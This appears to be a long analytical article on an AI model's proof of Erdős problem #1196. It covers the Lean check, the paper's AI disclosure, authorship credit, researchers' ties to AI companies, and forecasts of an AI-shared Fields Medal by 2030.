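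The model also influenced the mathematicians. Two of Arb's runs built their random chains by giving each prime a series of random clocks, which determine when the prime is multiplied into a growing number. Tao thought this looked easy to work with. He had Google's Gemini review the related literature, then developed the idea into what he called the "zeta process". He used it to sketch new proofs of weak forms of several classical theorems about the prime factors of large numbers. Alexeev and colleagues include the process in their paper and note that it was implicit in several of Arb's proofs.

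### What the computer check covers

Software also did most of the work of checking the proof in Lean, which is often listed among the human contributions. Barreto used Math, Inc.'s program Gauss, which the company had already used on much harder material. According to Scientific American, the company gave Gauss only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean code.

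Alexeev and colleagues write that Math, Inc. formalised "a version of our proof". The formalisation therefore confirms the theorem and a tidied argument for it, but not every line of the AI's raw output. The evidence that the raw output was sound comes from the people who read it.

The Lean statement also has to match the conjecture. Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures in Lean has a version of Bloom's entry for #1196. That version fixes one error function before x and the primitive set vary, so it doesn't mistakenly allow each set its own threshold.

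Lean's mathematical library gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so a set whose sum grew without limit would pass the test automatically. This is harmless here, because Erdős's 1935 result rules out such sets. Math, Inc.'s proof is in a separate file, so anyone relying on it should check the statement there as well.

### What the paper says about AI

The paper has six main theorems, and its disclosure section describes how AI was involved in the first proofs of five of them:

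| Result | AI's part in the first proof | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| #1196 | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro | None listed |
| #1217, on endless chains | A similar run | None listed |
| #164: the primes score highest | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted | The chain, and the suggestion of two lemmas |
| Odd numbers with at least k prime factors | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted | Not specified |
| Even numbers: {2} scores highest | GPT-5.4 Pro "helped prove" it | Not specified |
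| Sum of 1/n within a range | None mentioned | Presumably all of it |

The entry for #164 is the best evidence about #1196, because it shows that when people supplied an important part of a first proof, Alexeev and colleagues say what it was. They list no such contribution for #1196.

Problem #164 needed more help because, unlike #1196, it leaves no room for a small excess. The weight arriving at each number must therefore stay within its limit exactly, even for small numbers. In his blog post, Tao gives an inequality that helps to guarantee this. For every s above 1,

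Λ(1)/1ˢ + Λ(2)/2ˢ + Λ(3)/3ˢ + … ≤ log 2 / (2ˢ⁻¹ − 1),

where Λ is the von Mangoldt function. At s = 2, for example, the left side is about 0.57 and the right side about 0.69. The inequality appears to be one of the two lemmas that people suggested. Tao writes that in some cases, humans proposed key inequalities and AI tools quickly tested them numerically or even proved them. This one was already known in another form, and Tao adds a short proof of his own using probability, which he calls "particularly cute".

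ChatGPT also found references for the paper, proofread the text, wrote code for several of the pictures and suggested extra results. Five of the paper's remarks came from its suggestions, and the group discarded several others. One of the five extends the theorem to sets that are not quite primitive, such as {2, 4, 5}, where 2 divides 4 but no three members form a chain. Such a set splits into two primitive sets, here {2, 5} and {4}, so the upper limit on its score at most doubles.

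The disclosure states that the human authors "generated and reviewed" the final proofs, using the AI's as starting points "when appropriate". That sentence describes the proofs in the paper, for which the eight authors are responsible, while the line about the autonomous run describes the first proof of #1196, which the model produced. Someone could quote the sentence about the authors alone to show that people proved the theorem, or the line about the run to show that the AI did.

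Tao divides mathematical problem-solving into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, by which he means explaining it clearly and relating it to past and future work. He writes that AI made the first two "extremely rapid" here, while digestion was slower and needed expert attention. When the paper appeared three weeks after the chat, the group had Lean versions of two of the six theorems. Alexeev had produced the one for #164 with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

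An incident on Bloom's website suggests why people were still needed to digest the proof. After the paper came out, a commenter had ChatGPT draw a poster explaining it. Another commenter, in discussion with GPT-5.5 Thinking, found four major errors in the poster, including a wrong description of how the chain moves from one number to the next.

### When the correction goes too far

Some accounts credit people with work that the model did. Summarised Essays' *GPT-5.4 Pro Solves Erdős Problem #1196* (2026), an online summary of a thread on X, says that "researcher Price" constructed the proof "through a prompting process", but Price sent one message with no mathematical hints. The summary also says that OpenAI announced the result in June, about two months after Price posted it.

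A commenter on Hacker News argued that it took a thesis on Erdős problems to prompt the model and check its output. Lichtman, who wrote that thesis, did not write the prompt. The comment is partly right, because a specialist's knowledge was very useful for checking the answer, but Price did not need that knowledge to get the answer.

### Ties to AI companies

Several of the people who assessed or developed the proof had links to companies that stood to gain from it. Alexeev works at OpenAI, and Barreto had said he would soon join. Barreto had also co-authored *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the study led by OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind that tested Gemini on 700 Erdős problems.

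Lichtman is connected with Math, Inc. On 31 March, two weeks before Price's chat, he gave a talk for the Newton Institute in Cambridge called *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026). The abstract praises Gauss and includes the line "We are also pleased to share OpenGauss", a free version of the tool. The investment firm Hack VC lists him among the company's people in *Why we invested in Math Inc*. His Stanford HAI profile, *Jared Duker Lichtman*, lists only his Stanford posts, and Scientific American introduced him only as a Stanford mathematician. The paper's disclosure section credits Gauss with the Lean version but doesn't mention that one of the authors is connected with the company behind it.

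Hack VC also writes that Math, Inc. is the only company Tao works with. As an investor, Hack VC has good reason to mention a famous name, and its claim does not establish that the company pays Tao. In the paper, Tao says his funding comes from a university chair, a research fund, private donors and a US National Science Foundation grant.

These ties are a reason to discount some of the praise, and Scientific American should have told its readers about Lichtman's. They give little reason to doubt the proof, since the Lean file is public and anyone can rerun the check. They also make Lichtman's complaint about the raw output more believable, because someone hoping to promote AI mathematics had little to gain from calling the output "quite poor".

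### Who gets the credit

Critics of the Scientific American headline wanted the AI as its subject, and one on Hacker News proposed "ChatGPT, prompted by an amateur, solves an Erdős problem". Bloom's page for the problem ended up with almost the same wording, "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". This is the most accurate short description because it identifies both the source of the proof and what Price did.

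The paper lists Price, but not GPT-5.4 Pro, as a full author. Tao's blog post describes the solution as "an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)", meaning Price. The disclosure separates people's work from AI's but does not specify what each of the eight authors did. The paper credits Sawin and Lowther, who helped establish the exact weight, in a footnote rather than as authors.

By his own account, Price cannot defend the mathematics, which would rule him out as an author if every author must be able to do so. But he has a strong claim if authorship recognises people without whom the work would not have happened when it did, because the paper grew out of the answer he posted. Although the repeat runs suggest that other subscribers could have got a proof just as easily, Price was the one who asked and shared the result.

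Mathematicians had no settled rule for crediting AI. Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's website who works in customer service, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his. He digests, simplifies and generalises the model's output, much as the eight authors did with the proof of #1196.

OpenAI's own papers differ in who they name as author. In a paper dated 8 April, Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) named themselves as authors and stated that the proofs "are due to an internal model at OpenAI". The company's May paper on the unit distance problem named only "OpenAI" as its author. OpenAI's *Improved Long Gaps Between Primes* also lists only the company as author, and credits the model in the abstract: "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra."

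## The hope of a shared Fields Medal by 2030

Castelvecchi's feature in *Nature*, dated 21 May 2026, opens with Price and then turns to how far AI might go in mathematics. "I hope that perhaps by 2030," says Thang Luong, who heads Google DeepMind's Superhuman Reasoning team, "AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal."

The feature is a survey of the field, not just a retelling of the Scientific American article. Castelvecchi asked people outside the group of eight authors what they thought, which Scientific American had not done. Besides Lichtman, whose words come from a post on X, he quotes seven people directly, three of whom work for AI companies. Nature's print headline was a question about whether AI will "conquer the field". Online it became *‘It is incredible’: How AI is transforming mathematics*. The quotation is from Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, whom the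 headline does not name.

### A hope, not a forecast

Luong gave no probability, and people can hope for things they think unlikely. He also seems to be in the habit of expressing hopes with a timeframe. In a profile by the National University of Singapore, where he studied, he hopes that AI can help to cure cancer "in the next five to ten years". Lam (2025) asked him for predictions about the next decade in *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'*, and Luong answered that the future was hard to predict. He had once expected AI to need a long time to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but his own team's system had just reached the gold-medal standard.

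A hurried reader of the *Nature* feature could still take Luong's remark as a forecast. In the sentence before it, Castelvecchi writes that Bubeck and others expect AI to match the greatest mathematicians *on its own* sooner or later. Luong was talking about joint work and was much less definite.

A short search in five languages found no outlet that had reported the hope as a prediction, though it could easily have missed a small site. A June essay in Boston Review complains of "serious journals like Science and Nature repeating industry talking points", but it may be referring to other articles. The complaint would be a little unfair to this article, which names Luong's employer and includes Litt's criticism of the hype a few paragraphs later.

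### Who can win the medal

The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards the Fields Medal every four years at its congress. *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (Duong and Sumner, 2026) reported this year's awards from Philadelphia on 23 July, two months after the feature. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) gives Glasgow and Dublin as the hosts of the next congress, in 2030. A shared medal by 2030 would have to be awarded there, because the following congress should be in 2034. The committee needs time to compare candidates, so the work would probably have to exist by 2029.

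The International Mathematical Union publishes the rules on its *Fields Medal* page. A committee chooses at least two winners, with "a strong preference for four". The union's president normally chairs the committee, so Ulrike Tillmann, the incoming president, would probably be the chair for 2030. The other members' names stay secret until the ceremony.

A candidate must not turn 40 before 1 January of the congress year, so the 2030 winners must have been born in 1990 or later. Price will be young enough, but Luong, who was 38 in August 2025, will be too old.

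The page does not mention AI. Its rule about birthdays was clearly written with people in mind, but nothing on the page explicitly limits the medal to them. The eligibility rule for another International Mathematical Union (IMU) prize, in the *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award*, begins "All living, natural persons". The Fields rules have no such phrase, but its absence does not suggest that the IMU meant to make machines eligible. When the IMU drew up the Chern statutes in 2007, it was more likely to have been thinking of institutions and the dead.

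An AI model would meet the age limit if the rule were read literally. The medal's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because the medal recognises both existing work and "the promise of future achievement". GPT-5.4 Pro had a successor within about two weeks of proving #1196, so a committee would have to decide whether the promise belonged to the model, its successors or the company.

Mathematicians can win a Fields Medal for joint work. Yu Deng, one of the 2026 winners, called the medal "an important recognition for my works with collaborators" (Searcy, 2026, *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics*). Hong Wang, another winner, worked with Josh Zahl to settle the three-dimensional case of a famous question about rotating a needle (Prothom Alo, *Fields medal awarded to 4 young mathematicians*), but Zahl was not among the four winners. So the committee can honour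 one partner in a joint proof without the other, and it could do the same if the other partner were an AI.

### What would count as winning jointly

Luong did not say what would count as a shared medal. On the strictest reading, the IMU would have to name an AI system as a winner alongside a person. That looks very unlikely for 2030, since the IMU would have to change its rules or interpret them in a new way.

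On the loosest reading, a medal would count as shared if the winner had used AI at any point in the work. Nearly every candidate will probably have done so by 2030, so meeting that standard would mean little. Help that comes after the work is done shouldn't count either. Castelvecchi mentions that software from Math, Inc. helped translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work into Lean, but she had already won the medal for it in 2022.

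The most natural reading, between these extremes, is that a mathematician under the age limit wins for a theorem and the published record shows that an AI supplied an idea essential to its proof. The paper on #1196 is already a small-scale example, though its theorem is not nearly important enough to win the medal.

Giving the medal to someone who *built* a mathematical AI would be different, and there is a precedent in chemistry. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize for their protein-structure program AlphaFold. But the IMU has a separate prize for theoretical computer science, the Abacus Medal, and the Fields committee might well think that such a person should receive that instead.

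### What the others in the feature expected

| Person | Employer | Expectation | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong | Google DeepMind | AI and mathematicians share a Fields Medal (a hope) | "perhaps by 2030" |
| Bubeck | OpenAI | AI matches the greatest mathematicians on its own, then passes them | None |
| Mark Sellke | OpenAI | People go on choosing which problems to study | "For a while" |
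| Daniel Litt | University of Toronto | Sceptics are wrong about AI's potential | None |
| Javier Gómez-Serrano | Brown University | Doesn't "even dare to think" about it | Five years |

Bubeck and Luong work for companies that sell these models, which may colour their predictions. But the academics in the feature were not much more cautious about the future. Litt, who found the proof of #1196 only "reasonably interesting", was puzzled that AI was not already making big discoveries, because the systems have more mathematical knowledge than any person, reason well and don't get tired or discouraged. He could not say whether human mathematicians have a "secret sauce" that the models lack.

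In March 2025 Litt also bet Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he put his chance of losing below 25 per cent. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

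*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets strict terms. The AI must produce a number theory paper without detailed mathematical guidance, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. In April 2026, the month of Price's chat, traders on that prediction market put the chance at 63 per cent. An Annals-quality paper would not necessarily be enough for a Fields Medal, but it would be at roughly the right level.

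Jacob Tsimerman went further in July, a few days after winning a Fields Medal. Freiberger and Thomas report that he ended his prize lecture by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, and would propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. He too had a tie to an AI company, having just announced that he was joining one. Freiberger and Thomas name it as Google DeepMind, but Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* names OpenAI, which is more likely to be right because that article is about the move itself.

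### Four results and a page limit

Castelvecchi writes that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, the one claim in the feature that anyone could soon test. He names no source for the figure, but it probably came from Luong. Luong adds that models Google was testing could already do better and might soon reach ten pages, but that a hundred pages was "not within their capabilities right now".

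Four results that bear on this, and on the medal, came out between May and December:

- On 20 May, OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which a model had found after a single prompt, according to Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge*.
- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as The News International's *Chinese Fields Medalist winner makes unusual AI bet* (2026) reported.
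- In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof.
- In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to the news site GeekRadar.

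The day before the feature's official date, OpenAI announced the 18-page unit distance proof, which exceeded the page limit Castelvecchi had described. He may still have been right about the models the public could use, because OpenAI's was internal. But Luong's competitor had already exceeded the ten pages he expected "soon", and Litt's puzzle about the missing big discoveries was also out of date.

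After that, counting pages became a poor way to measure progress. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and a limit on what one model can write in one answer hardly matters with that many agents. Famous problems also don't always need long proofs. Three of the four results show that something mathematicians had hoped or believed was impossible can happen, and a single well-chosen example is enough to prove that. Gowers had noticed this pattern in August. The Riemann hypothesis is the exception, since the AI had to prove that all of the infinitely many cases behave as expected.

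In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a known result on how many of the relevant points obey it. The full proof came only about three months later.

A great proof can take up hundreds of pages, and experts may need months of explanation before they trust it, as Fortune (2026) noted in July. A check in Lean can replace much of that trust, but people still need just as much explanation to understand a long proof.

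### How other forecasts fared

The headline of the Financial Times article *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) raised the possibility of a medal for AI eleven months before Luong did. The article was about a weekend in Berkeley at which mathematicians tested AI models on new problems.

Forecasts with deadlines for AI in mathematics go back much further, and the early ones did badly. According to the essay in Boston Review, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon expected in the late 1950s that computers would match people at mathematics and chess within ten years. Chess took about forty years. The essay also mentions a 2019 prediction by Christian Szegedy, then at Google, that a superhuman mathematician would emerge by 2029. Szegedy's forecast looks far better now than it did in June 2026, when a sceptical reader could still have grouped it with Newell and Simon's.

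Some recent forecasts were too cautious. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus can estimate when an AI system working independently will solve a Millennium Prize Problem and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Early in 2025 the middle estimate was March 2034, as shown on Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author*. By November 2025 it had moved later, to June 2035, according to a page started by isinlor (2020). OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the seven, ten months after that. The forecasting question may still be open, because journals are slow and people may argue about "independently". Only 20 people had contributed to the November figure, so it is a weak guide to what experts thought.

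Metaculus users also made a forecast similar to Luong's. In early 2025, their median estimate for when a computer program would be listed as an author in the *Annals of Mathematics* was May 2030. That outcome depends on the journal's editors as much as on the program's abilities, just as a Fields Medal depends on a committee.

*The AI expectations gap*, a pair of surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, is the nearest thing to a forecast for scientific prizes more broadly. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Anthropic surveyed both groups in August, before the Navier–Stokes solution. Being capable of such a discovery also doesn't mean winning a prize for it by 2030, because Nobel committees often wait decades. The Fields Medal committee has to act sooner because of the medal's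 age limit.

### Who would go up to collect it

When Luong spoke, it was unclear whether AI could do work worthy of a Fields Medal, but the doubt now is whether mathematicians would do enough of the work to share one. A person under 40 who had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone would be close to certain of a medal. If a model did nearly all the work, the committee may have nobody to give it to. OpenAI lists only the company as author on some of its papers, which makes choosing a recipient harder because the medal goes to people under 40 and these papers do not single out a person.

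The Navier–Stokes work shows how awkward the choice could become. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, Live Science reports. OpenAI's solution needed an outside force acting on the fluid. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that the equations can break down without one. Their proof has two named people behind it and Tao described it as heavily AI-assisted, which makes it the closest match so far to what Luong described. Whether it could win in 2030 would depend on their ages, how much of the proof was theirs and what the committee made of the dispute.

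The committee may not be sympathetic to AI companies. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration in September about a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and mathematics. Past winners often sit on the committee, as Tao did for the 2018 medals. Members who object to the industry could still choose a mathematician who used its products, but their objections make a medal for the product itself even less likely.

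Luong could also reasonably claim a joint win if the 2030 committee honoured a mathematician for making an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis understandable. The committee might do so if it agreed with Tao's lecture at the Philadelphia congress. Freiberger and Thomas report that he pointed out that nobody gets a medal for refereeing papers, and wanted mathematicians to place more value on checking solutions, explaining them clearly and working them into what the next generation learns.
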